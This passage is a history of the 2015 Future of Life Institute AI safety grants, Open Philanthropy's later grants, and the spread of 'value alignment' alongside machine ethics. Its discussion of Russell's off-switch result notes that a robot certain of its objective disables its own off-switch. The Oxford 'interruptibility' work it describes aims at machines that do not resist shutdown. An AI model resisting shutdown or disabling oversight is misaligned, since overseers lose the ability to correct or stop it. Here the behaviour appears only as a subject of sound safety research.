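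The extra money also solved an accounting problem. Musk had capped his contribution to this round at $6 million and required the Institute to spread it over three years at $2 million a year. Most applicants wanted the same amount each year, so any short project left money unused in the later years. Suppose, with invented figures, that three-year projects take up $1.7 million a year and one-year projects take up the other $300,000 in the first year. Then $300,000 goes unused in each of the next two years, and the Institute can award only $5.4 million of its $6 million. Open Philanthropy's money came without this restriction. Lempel also helped to rework the budgets of about ten projects, in some cases by stretching one or two years of funding over a longer period.

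Open Philanthropy was pleased with the proposals, though it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the Institute had led it to expect. It liked their variety because it thought nobody could yet know which lines of research would matter. With low confidence, it picked out a few that looked promising, including work on making AI systems explain themselves, cope with unfamiliar situations and recognise when they are uncertain. It also saw some value in early attempts to have machines learn what people value, and named the projects of Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano. It thought the panel had judged the proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academia or "the existing AI safety field". It did not say whether the panel had favoured or neglected machine ethics.

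In 2017, Open Philanthropy tried to assess what its money had changed. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute, although the panel might have funded some of them anyway by reducing other awards. Six of the eight had made fairly good progress after a year. Amodei's place on the panel may have mattered as much as the money. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten advanced and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, without being certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

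The people awarding the grants knew many of the recipients. Daniel Dewey, who had drafted the research agenda with Russell and Tegmark, helped to run the competition. He was a friend and former colleague of a GiveWell analyst involved in the decision, and later joined Open Philanthropy. GiveWell disclosed this and other similar ties, including that five applicants had worked for or been associated with the Future of Humanity Institute. Russell and Francesca Rossi, who both won awards, sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board. Such ties were hard to avoid in a field this small, but the Institute kept its reviewers' names confidential, so outsiders could not check how it had handled these ties. Some applicants raised concerns about who was on the panel.

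### Money pledged, recommended and paid

Accounts of the programme often confuse three sums: the $10 million Musk pledged, the $6 million of it meant for this first round, and the total of about $11 million once Open Philanthropy's contribution was added. The Future of Life Institute planned to hold back the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. It later ran another round of AI safety grants, which included $200,000 for Peter Stone's project on "moral feedback" for robots.

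The second sum is the amount recommended. The Future of Life Institute advised a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the fund paid the recipients' institutions, so the column of figures in the Institute's list of winners is headed "Amount Recommended". The Institute gave the total as "about $7 million" in July 2015 and $7.1 million in its annual report, but its current programme page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The 37 amounts in the list add up to $6,704,830. The Institute has not explained the differences, though later changes to individual budgets might account for some of them.

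The Future of Life Institute paid out the grants gradually. Payments were due to begin on 1 September 2015, after checks on the recipients. A three-year award was in practice a series of one-year grants, and the Institute warned applicants that a committee would probably reduce some of these or end them early, based on annual progress reports. In 2015 the Institute spent $2.9 million overall, 89% of it on these research grants. This came to about $2.6 million, less than 40% of the recommended total, and most of it was first instalments.

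*Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), published in Fortune on the day of the announcement, incorrectly reported both that the 37 groups had already received their shares of the $7 million and that all of it came from Musk's $10 million.

### What the 37 projects were about

The Institute divided its list only into project, centre and conference or education grants. The table below sorts the awards by subject, based on the main work described in each title and summary, not the investigator's background. The last row contains all grants for conferences, courses and centres, whatever their topic, along with studies that forecast AI's development or set priorities for safety work.

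| Category | Awards | Amount recommended | Share | Principal investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning human preferences or values | 4 | $639,939 | 9.5% | Christiano, Evans, Russell, Sotala |
| Building ethical principles into machines | 3 | $675,000 | 10.1% | Conitzer, Rossi, Weld |
| Other technical safety | 17 | $2,516,894 | 37.5% | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon, Fallenstein, Herd, R. Kumar, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Parkes, Platzer, Rubinstein, Selman, Steunebrink, Veloso, Weller, Ziebart |
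| Law, policy and economics | 5 | $655,210 | 9.8% | Asaro, Roff, Webb, Wellman, Wooldridge |
| Forecasting, education and centres | 8 | $2,217,787 | 33.1% | Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% | |

Projects on learning values from people and projects on building ethics into machines each received about a tenth of the money. The $35,000 difference between the two categories means little, because moving one modest award from one to the other would reverse their order.

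Most of the technical money went to problems that belong to neither. Alex Aiken of Stanford planned to write software with formal proofs of its correctness. Thomas Dietterich wanted AI systems to recognize situations their designers had not anticipated and ask people for help. Manuela Veloso planned to make AI systems explain their decisions. Most of the money in the last row is a single $1.5 million award for a policy research centre under Nick Bostrom at Oxford, jointly with Cambridge. The other seven awards in that row total $717,787.

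Several of these placements are debatable:

- Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 for "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". By its title this is alignment work, but she planned to build toy models of systems that accept correction and to study the mathematics of reasoning agents, with no learning of values from people, so it is under other technical safety.
- Long Ouyang ($99,750) wanted programming tools to infer what a user really means from a few examples. That is a kind of preference learning, confined to writing programs.
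- Christiano ($50,000) proposed that a system should act as its human operator would have acted if she had been involved. It would be predicting her decisions more than learning her values, though Open Philanthropy counted it as value learning.
- Vincent Conitzer ($200,000) planned to use machine learning on people's moral judgements, so his project could go in either of the first two rows.
- Adrian Weller ($50,000) had a project on "self-policing" AI agents, and what they police could include ethics.
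- Michael Wooldridge ($125,000) was to work towards a code of ethics for AI research. In the Andersons' terms that is ethics for the people who build machines, so it is under law and policy.
- Michael Wellman ($200,000) studied AI threats to the financial system, which is as much computer science as economics.
- Bart Selman's small award ($24,950), on what complexity theory implies for scaling up AI, might count as forecasting.

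Neither subject received a fifth of the money, even under the most generous sorting. Moving the grants to Fallenstein, Ouyang and Conitzer into the first row would raise it to $1,189,689, or 17.7% of the total. Moving the grants to Weller and Wooldridge and the one for Wendell Wallach's workshops into the second row would raise it to $1,030,000, or 15.4%.

### Learning what people value

Russell's award was the largest of the 32 project grants. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, gives the amount recommended as $342,727 and the title as "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning". Russell wanted a mathematical framework for value alignment and methods for achieving it, based on a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which a person and a robot are partners in a game. The robot tries to satisfy the person but doesn't know at first what the person wants. The second half of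 the title refers to decisions about how long to think before acting. A robot has to make such decisions itself and allow for human limitations when it interprets what people do. Russell pointed out, for example, that our failure to cure cancer so far does not show that we don't care about it. The first results included "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016.

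Evans, at Oxford, questioned the method's assumption that people act rationally. He pointed out that people procrastinate, act on impulse, and often plan worse routes than Google Maps. He received $227,212 for a proposal to write algorithms that allow for these failings, run them on real data about people's choices, and compare the preferences they inferred with those people reported. He also planned to study whether a machine could learn all human values this way. Kaj Sotala received $20,000, the smallest of the 37 awards, for work on teaching AI systems human values by giving them human-like concepts.

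Of the 37 titles, only Russell's contains "value alignment", and his award was 5.1% of the recommended money. Fallenstein's contains "aligning", and Evans's and Sotala's both contain "human values". No title contains "machine ethics", but Conitzer's, Rossi's, Daniel Weld's and Wooldridge's each contain "ethics" or "ethical". Those four awards total $800,000.

### Machine ethics among the winners

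Conitzer's project at Duke University, "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence", resembled the proposals in *Moral Machines*. He observed that most AI systems decide by consequences alone, while people also give weight to rights, family roles, past promises and motives. Under the plan included in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, his team would collect morally relevant features from moral philosophy, surveys of ordinary people and machine learning on human judgements. It would then use game theory and social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision, to weigh these features when they conflict. This was a hybrid design in Allen's sense. The Institute's list includes only principal investigators, so it omits Conitzer's collaborator Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a moral philosopher at Duke.

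Rossi, then at the University of Padua and president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, received $275,000, the second-largest project grant, for "Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems". Weld, at the University of Washington, received $200,000 for "Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning". "Computational ethics" was the Institute's survey's name for machine ethics. Planning programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and Weld objected that they could not tell harmful side effects from harmless ones. He wanted a way to specify social norms that a system would never knowingly violate.

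A rule that the system must not violate is the kind of top-down design the Andersons and Arkin had worked on, but the failure Weld wanted to prevent is the one Russell had described in his Edge comment. Weld could have submitted his proposal to the Institute as either machine ethics or value alignment with very little rewriting.

All three were computer scientists, and none is among the dozen machine ethicists whose work the research agenda or the survey cites. Two of that dozen, Wallach and Peter Asaro, led winning projects. Wallach received $180,000 for "Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines", three workshops that the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, would convene. In the proposal, the organisers complained that researchers on these problems often repeated work from neighbouring fields because they were unaware of it. Russell and Selman joined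 Wallach as co-chairs of the first workshop, in April 2016. Asaro received $116,974 to study who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. His subject was regulation, though he also intended to separate causal, legal and moral agency.

Wallach's and Asaro's awards total $296,974, close to the $299,310 total for MIRI's two awards, to Fallenstein and Grace. People with concerns close to MIRI's received far more overall, mostly because of Bostrom's centre, which alone received about five times as much as Wallach and Asaro together. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy also counted eight grants to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and had taken up AI risk as a cause. It thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without the grants.

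The Institute gave machine ethics little publicity when it announced the winners. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) gives six examples of the funded work. The first covers the three projects on learning people's preferences from their behaviour, and the second is MIRI's project on superintelligence. The others are Veloso's project on explanations, a study of AI's economic effects, Heather Roff's work on human control of weapons, and Bostrom's centre. It omits Conitzer's, Weld's and Wallach's projects. It quotes Rossi, but only praising the programme for its "emphasis on safe AI and multidisciplinarity".

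Allen, Moor and the Andersons are not on the list of winners, and nobody outside the process can tell whether they applied. The Institute shared the rejected proposals with Open Philanthropy, which said it could not publish them. The published record does not show whether a machine ethicist missing from the list lost to a better proposal, lost because the reviewers did not know the field, or never heard of the competition.

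## How Open Philanthropy's grants and new institutions spread the term

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund the 2015 competition, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch a research centre under Russell at Berkeley. The grant was 16 times Russell's award in the competition and more than four-fifths of the total recommended for all its 37 projects.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

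Open Philanthropy wanted AI safety to become an established academic field. It was still studying how philanthropists build new fields, but its impression was that the successful ones had very often funded academic centres. A centre would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about the subject and let committed ones spend more of their time on it. Open Philanthropy also thought Russell had a good reputation among his colleagues and was more focused on the risks it worried about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of.

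None of these reasons depends on what Russell called his subject. Open Philanthropy used "value alignment" only once in its write-up of the grant, in the first of four topics that the Center "may focus on". The other three were how to define values in terms a machine can only partly observe, such as "health"; how human value systems are structured; and conceptual questions such as trade-offs between people. Open Philanthropy called the field "AI safety" when it explained what it was paying for.

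The phrase was more prominent in the publicity. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, Conn (2016) wrote that the Center would "focus on research around value alignment". By December, in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Conn (2016) was calling value alignment a phrase that "often pops up" in discussions of AI safety and ethics. This is an impression from an organisation that often used the phrase itself.

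Open Philanthropy listed no reservations about the Center, but it published a forecast giving only a 50% chance that in two years the Center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The grant alone could not support that much spending, since it averages about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later.

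Russell had some other money, including about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a research arm of the US military, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of it already had a use or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result. It understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other likely donor. The Center therefore probably would not have launched in 2016 without this grant.

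One result from Russell's group shows what value alignment meant at Berkeley in practice. A robot can announce its plan, which gives a person the chance to switch it off, or it can go ahead without asking. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20 (invented numbers). Its two options then have these expected values:

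going ahead = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

announcing the plan = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The second line assumes that the person knows whether the plan is good and switches the robot off only if it is bad. The robot does better by announcing the plan, so it has a reason to leave its off-switch alone. A robot that is certain of its objective expects only to lose by being stopped, so, as Conn reports, it disables the switch. Uncertainty helps less if the person often makes mistakes, because then the robot also loses good plans.

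### Open Philanthropy's other grants

Open Philanthropy had made AI a major priority for 2016. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that people were doing far less work on the risks than they usefully could, and that some technical problems relevant to "accident risks" were ready to be worked on. The table lists Open Philanthropy's main grants of 2016 and 2017 to organisations connected with this history, and its later grants to Russell's Center. It does not include all of its AI grants.

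| Date | Recipient | Sum | Open Philanthropy's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | "AI safety" |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 over five years | "AI safety"; "value alignment" as one topic |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | "potential risks"; "value alignment problem" in a summary of the reasons |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | "potential risks" |
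| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 | "potential risks" |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 over three years | "alignment research" |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years | "potential risks" |
| November 2019 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $200,000 over two years | "potential risks" |
| January 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11,955,246 over five years | "potential risks" |

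OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old, received about 72% of the money listed for 2016 and 2017. Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people and thought its full reasoning would be too difficult to explain. Good Ventures records that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, to oversee its safety and governance work with another member. His aims on the board included encouraging "alignment research".

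MIRI's first grant is the only one in the table for which the phrase seems to have counted in the recipient's favour. Open Philanthropy made the grant "despite strong reservations", according to Good Ventures. Its technical advisers thought MIRI's mathematical research was less likely to reduce the risks than other work, and unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. But according to a published summary of *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, its reasons for making the grant included MIRI's "early articulation of the value alignment problem". Yudkowsky had called the problem Friendly AI when he first described it, so Open Philanthropy, or whoever wrote the summary, applied Russell's name to it retrospectively. Open Philanthropy increased its support sharply the following year.

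Open Philanthropy made smaller grants to the Future of Humanity Institute and AI Impacts. The institute planned to use most of its money to build up its reserves, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). AI Impacts, the forecasting project that Grace had run on a small award from the 2015 programme, was to study strategic questions (Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) gives the sum).

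Open Philanthropy's three grants to Russell's Center total $17.7 million. The small supplement paid for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records that the last grant was meant to expand the Center's research and student training, and that its amount was revised in April 2024. Open Philanthropy described the aim of both these grants as dealing with potential risks from advanced AI. It funded most of the research on value alignment at Berkeley but did not use the term much.

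Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, explaining in a newsletter that the new name better suited a funder and adviser working with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its co-founders Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

Its current spending on AI safety is harder to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving — Description* (2026) puts the figure for 2023 at about $46 million, which probably made Coefficient Giving the largest funder of AI safety in the world. It also gives a total of about $336 million for 2017 to 2024, or 12% of the funder's total giving, but takes this from an outside analysis on LessWrong. Neither figure covers 2025 or 2026. Coefficient Giving was still active in 2026, when it was inviting people to found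 new organisations for "unsolved AI safety problems that no one owns".

### The Leverhulme Centre's project

The term reached Britain through the Leverhulme Trust's funding. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, based at Cambridge, named one of its research projects the Value Alignment Project and credited Russell with the phrase "value alignment problem". The project's purpose was to prevent AI systems from "inadvertently acting in ways inimical to human values". Teams at Russell's Center and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute led it.

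The Oxford team's examples went beyond learning what people value. They included how to make a machine "interruptible", so that it does not resist being shut down, and how a learning system should behave if it is penalized each time it checks its reward. The 2015 research agenda had put shutdown and the choice of the right goal under separate headings, but the Leverhulme Centre placed work on both under value alignment.

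Russell already had the Leverhulme money when Open Philanthropy was considering his Berkeley grant, so Open Philanthropy did not start this project. It separately funded both of the leading teams, so from 2017 the same researchers were working on the subject with money from both sources.

### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute brought the phrase to a much larger audience in January 2017, when it held a conference for 146 people at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. The participants included Russell, Bengio, Rossi, Bostrom, Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. The Institute had spent months collecting views on what principles should govern AI, and the participants argued over its draft and edited it into a list of 23 principles.

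One of these, headed "Value Alignment", calls on designers to build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". The principle doesn't recommend a method, so it is compatible with both a top-down design and Russell's approach.

The open letter from Puerto Rico, two years earlier, had not contained the phrase. In the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), Max Tegmark describes that letter as vague and says the new principles had "real teeth" because they mentioned superintelligence and existential risk. According to the report, 1,273 AI researchers signed the principles, while CSER puts the total number of signatories at over 1,500. The signatories endorsed all 23 principles together, so their signatures are weak evidence of what any of them thought about this one.

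The report also lists value alignment, privacy and transparency as near-term issues in the principles, and superintelligence as a longer-term one. Like Russell in his Edge answer, the Institute was now also applying the phrase to machines of the near future.

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute held a public discussion of the principles. In an article on aligning AI with human values, it asked readers how a system could be aligned "with you and everyone else in the world at the same time". The article was the fifth most-read of the year on the Institute's website.

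Open Philanthropy does not seem to have paid for the conference directly. It gave the Institute $100,000 for general support in March 2016, but the Institute expected to raise the conference's cost of at least $150,000 from other sources. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* describes the planned conference as worthwhile and expresses reservations only about the Institute's news service and its campaign against nuclear weapons. General support still makes it easier for an organisation to spend its other money on a conference. The Institute's 2017 report thanks Musk, Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, but does not list which projects each donor funded.

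### New York and Long Beach

Machine ethicists and alignment researchers also met at conferences where both groups used the term. In October 2016, New York University's centres for the study of mind and for bioethics held a conference on the ethics of AI. NYU's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) names both as hosts and mentions no outside sponsor, so there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for it.

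The organisers asked how best to design AI that "aligns with human values" and whether it was possible or desirable to build moral principles into AI, and they gave the two questions separate sessions. Rossi spoke on the Friday under "Building Morality into Machines", and Russell and Yudkowsky spoke on the Saturday under "Artificial Intelligence and Human Values". The division was not strict. On the Friday, the philosopher Peter Railton argued that engineers should ask how to build robots that can learn ethics instead of how to build ethics into them, which sounds closer to Russell's project than to a list of rules.

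Wendell Wallach, a machine ethicist, was the only speaker in New York with "value alignment" in his title. NYU's programme lists his talk as "Moral Machines: From Machine Ethics to Value Alignment". Russell called his talk "Provably Beneficial AI". Wallach evidently thought "value alignment" was replacing "machine ethics" as the name of his field, and he disliked the change.

The Future of Life Institute devoted a workshop to the ethics of value alignment in Long Beach, California, on 9 and 10 December 2017. Perry (2017), in *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop*, explained that the discussion so far had mainly involved technical researchers and had largely ignored social, political and philosophical questions, including whose values a machine should follow, who should decide, and what to do when nobody is sure which moral view is right. The Institute wanted philosophers, social scientists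 and lawyers to help answer these questions.

Wallach and both Andersons took part in the workshop. Susan Anderson's biography in the Future of Life Institute's *The Ethics of Value Alignment 2017* (2017) still lists "machine ethics" among her specialities, but the couple's talk, on an example of ethical behaviour in machines, now came under the heading of value alignment. The organisers put it in the short-term session with talks by Wallach and Rossi. Bostrom, Tegmark and Krakovna spoke in the long-term session, so the workshop divided the subject much as the 2015 agenda had.

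Perry later described the subject more broadly, saying in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017) that value alignment "inherently includes ethics and governance". His co-organiser, Meia Chita-Tegmark, named the Institute's partners for the workshop as the Berggruen Institute, a research institute in Los Angeles, and "CFAR", which may be a transcription error for CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. She did not name Open Philanthropy as a partner, though it donated to the Institute that year.

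The 2015 grants, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, spread the older name "machine ethics" as well as "value alignment". By the end of 2016 they had paid for 15 workshops and five university courses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), and the winners had published more than 40 academic works. The list for 2017 includes Russell's papers on value alignment and a collection edited by Wallach and Asaro, *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics*. Wallach also used his grant to organise workshops, and the report on them, The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*, includes Shannon Vallor's chapter "Value Alignment and Machine Ethics".

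### Business ethicists and philosophers take up the term

Some scholars adopted the phrase to criticise how AI researchers were using it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most research dealt with the "alignment" and neglected the "value". The three worked on business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pennsylvania, neither of which is in the grants table above.

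They distinguished "mimetic" value alignment, in which a machine imitates what people do, say or prefer, from "anchored" value alignment, in which its designers tie its behaviour to a value that matters for its own sake, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to an armed attacker who asks where your spouse is.

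Kim and his co-authors object that imitation tries to derive an "ought" from an "is". Even if few people told the truth, that would not make lying ethical. A defender of imitation could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and his co-authors reply that most people cheat a little, that machines copying this would do harm, and that people do not want for themselves all the values they see in others. Their examples are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist and misogynistic language from Twitter users, and a robot wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. The wheelchair worked because its designers had shown it considerate pedestrians, and it might have learned to jostle people if it had been trained on a crowded New York street.

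This objection applies more strongly to plain imitation than to Russell's method, which treats behaviour only as evidence of what people want. But it still partly applies to Russell's method, because some people really prefer to cheat. Kim and his co-authors recommend a hybrid that takes its principles from ethics and the facts needed to apply them from observation.

They also classify the Andersons' work as hybrid value alignment, because the Andersons' program learned a general principle from professional ethicists' judgements. So by 2018, academics with no obvious stake in the new name were using it for research that the Andersons had long called machine ethics.

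*The Challenge of Value Alignment*, a 2021 chapter by Gabriel and Ghazavi, extended the term further, to problems already visible in ordinary software, such as racially biased parole recommendations and facial analysis programs that work badly for women and people who are not white. Gabriel and Ghazavi call these cases of "social value misalignment". The chapter traces the idea of value alignment to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Iason Gabriel was a philosopher at Google's DeepMind, so a technology company was by then supporting philosophical work on the subject.

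Russell's explanation covers part of this, since a parole program whose objective leaves out fairness will ignore it. But Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that most technical work considers one person and one machine. They argue that a system affecting a whole society has to be aligned with many people who disagree, and that technical researchers could learn from established methods of consulting the people a technology affects.

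### From "value alignment" to "alignment"

Meanwhile, AI researchers were gradually dropping "value" from "value alignment", though many people used both forms. Yudkowsky called his New York talk "Difficulties of AGI Alignment" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most things people can), and Open Philanthropy wrote of "alignment research" in its OpenAI grant. After the main machine-learning conference of 2016, the Future of Life Institute described Russell's paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as addressing "the value alignment problem". The 2017 conference had a workshop called "Aligned AI", whose organisers still promised, in the description published by NeurIPS, to discuss "three central challenges in value alignment". The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on that conference, mentions the "Aligned AI" workshop and then begins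 a list of "Value alignment papers". The shorter name suited work on shutdown and obedience, where a machine need not learn anybody's values. Philosophers such as Gabriel had good reason to keep the longer one because values were their subject.

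## What the machine ethicists objected to

Machine ethicists noticed the term "value alignment" well before anyone shortened it. Most of the evidence about their reaction comes from Wendell Wallach, who heard the term in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and spent the next three years running workshops that brought the two groups together.

### Wallach's account of Puerto Rico

In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Wallach said he and James Moor were the only people at the Puerto Rico conference who had been active in machine ethics. He first heard the term "value alignment" there. He concluded that most of the people using it had "little or no understanding" that a field called machine ethics had ever existed.

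Wallach had told a livelier version in a 2018 lecture published by the Carnegie Council. He said that as soon as he heard Russell use the term, he went up to him and told him it sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine morality, or perhaps machine ethics (Wallach had forgotten which he said). By Wallach's account, Russell gave him "the doe-eye look" and had no idea what he was talking about.

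According to Wallach, Russell was then proposing that machines could learn to align themselves with human values by observing human behaviour, and so stay under control even at human-level intelligence. Wallach considered this "just another form of machine ethics", because he and Colin Allen had described this kind of learning years before. In 2019, however, he called value alignment and machine ethics "very different projects" that were only then converging.

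These are one man's memories of a short conversation, given three and four years later, and they are somewhat at odds with the research priorities document. Russell co-wrote that document, which mentions machine ethics and draws on Wallach and Allen's book. But the dated version came out on 23 January, after the conference, so the drafters may have added those passages because Wallach spoke up. It's also possible that Daniel Dewey or Max Tegmark wrote them, rather than Russell. Either way, at least one drafter knew of the field by the end of January.

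According to the final report of Wallach's workshops, the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference had invited a few social scientists, legal theorists and philosophers, and the AI researchers there thought the gathering unusually broad. Wallach was struck by how few people came from machine ethics, engineering ethics or the study of how complex systems fail. The report concludes that the organisers evidently knew little about this work or "did not consider that work a high priority".

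Ignorance of a field is a failing that reading can correct, whereas giving the field low priority is a judgement about what matters. The organisers could have defended that judgement, since their main subject was the safety of AGI and, as the report acknowledges, the neglected fields mostly studied nearer-term problems.

### The Hastings Center workshops

Wallach responded by joining Russell and Bart Selman in applying to the Future of Life Institute for a grant. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, later joined them as a fourth co-chair. The Hastings Center ran the three workshops, which each lasted two days and had 20 to 25 people.

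The introduction to the final report dates the start of the series to the autumn of 2015, but Russell's essay in the same report puts the first workshop in April 2016. So does Wallach (2016), in *Silo-Busting*, the slides for a talk at the Institute's Asilomar meeting. (The slides carry the date January 2016, evidently a slip for 2017, when the meeting took place.)

The report lists 50 participants. Allen, Ronald Arkin, Shannon Vallor, John Sullins and Selmer Bringsjord had all worked on machine ethics. Russell brought several colleagues from Berkeley, and Nate Soares came from MIRI. Dewey, by then at Open Philanthropy, also took part. So did Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld, the three computer scientists with 2015 grants for building ethics into machines. The list also includes Yann LeCun and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but not the Andersons or Moor.

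At the first workshop, the participants introduced their approaches. They agreed to leave out unemployment, autonomous weapons and purely legal questions, which other groups were already handling. At the second workshop, in the autumn of 2016, participants compared value alignment and machine ethics in more depth.

The third, in April 2018, considered a personal digital assistant that books its user's flights, screens his calls and manages his money. Russell listed the problems its designers would have to solve. The assistant would start out not knowing its user's preferences and would have to infer them, partly from the behaviour of similar users, and weigh the harm a mistake could do against the nuisance of asking. It must also not steal, give away passwords, or constantly pester other people for its user's benefit. The participants then imagined many such assistants cooperating, first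 to schedule meetings and later to coordinate share purchases in ways that border on illegal collusion.

Vocabulary caused some of the trouble between the two groups. In his lecture, Wallach said AI researchers and ethicists used words related to "utility" in totally different ways and could argue for a few hours before realising it. An ethicist who hears "utility function" is likely to think of Bentham and happiness, but an AI researcher's utility function could just as well reward a machine for making paper clips.

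According to the report, the AI researchers were "open but skeptical that ethicists had much to offer", and tended to think that ethicists made the issues too complicated. The machine ethicists thought the AI researchers' proposals "somewhat naïve" and "overly simplistic". The report doesn't identify who held these opinions or how many did. Wallach, who edited it, was a party to the dispute, although Russell, Selman and Rossi also contributed. Its pages are still marked "draft".

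The two groups agreed on some things. At one workshop, Russell asked participants whether they would want work on controlling superintelligence to begin now if there were even a ten percent chance of it arriving within fifty years. Everyone there accepted that the possibility deserved to be taken seriously, but they still disagreed about how seriously, and about whether work on today's systems would help.

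Wallach and his colleagues complained that the newcomers did not know the earlier work, left ethicists out, took too simple an approach, and got the money and attention. The evidence is much stronger for some of these four complaints than for others, though people often treat them as one.

### Not knowing the earlier work

Wallach made this complaint in all three of his accounts. The most general version is in the workshop report, which says that when Russell and others first proposed value alignment, "few in the AI community were aware" that a community of scholars had spent the preceding decade working on machine ethics.

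Vallor, then a philosopher at Santa Clara University, put it more gently in her chapter of the report, writing that the proponents of value alignment and of machine ethics "were not always well aware of one another's research efforts". She blamed the separation of academic disciplines. In 2019, Wallach said that the computer scientists at his workshops knew very little about ethics, but conceded that the ethicists did not necessarily understand the new problems in AI in much depth either.

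By March 2018, publications on value alignment had begun citing some of the older work in machine ethics. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) introduces the problem with a list of references that begins with a 2005 article by Allen, Iva Smit and Wallach, ahead of Yudkowsky, Soares and Russell. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, opens its survey of related work with Wallach and Allen and describes machine ethics as closely related to value alignment. Machine ethicists were getting credit for their work, though often as early contributors to a field that others had named.

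Some scholars who write about machine ethics think alignment came first. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, a position paper for a Norwegian AI symposium in June 2025, Vishwanath and Slavkovik date alignment to Norbert Wiener's warning about the purposes people put into machines, decades before machine ethics had a name. This dating is generous, because Wiener described the danger but did not found a field. By the same standard, one could date machine ethics to 1942, when Isaac Asimov published his laws of robotics.

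### Leaving ethicists out

Wallach and Allen had made this complaint before, when they saw the list of attendees for the AAAI's 2009 panel. The Puerto Rico conference was slightly better, with two machine ethicists attending.

David Roscoe, chair of the Hastings Center's advisory council, attended the workshops as the only layperson. He noticed a "discernible tension" between people at the centre of AI development and the lawyers, bioethicists, psychologists and others concerned about its effects. The discussions were respectful, he wrote, but the outsiders had a nagging fear that collaboration would fall short and they would have to trust the insiders to make the right decisions for everyone.

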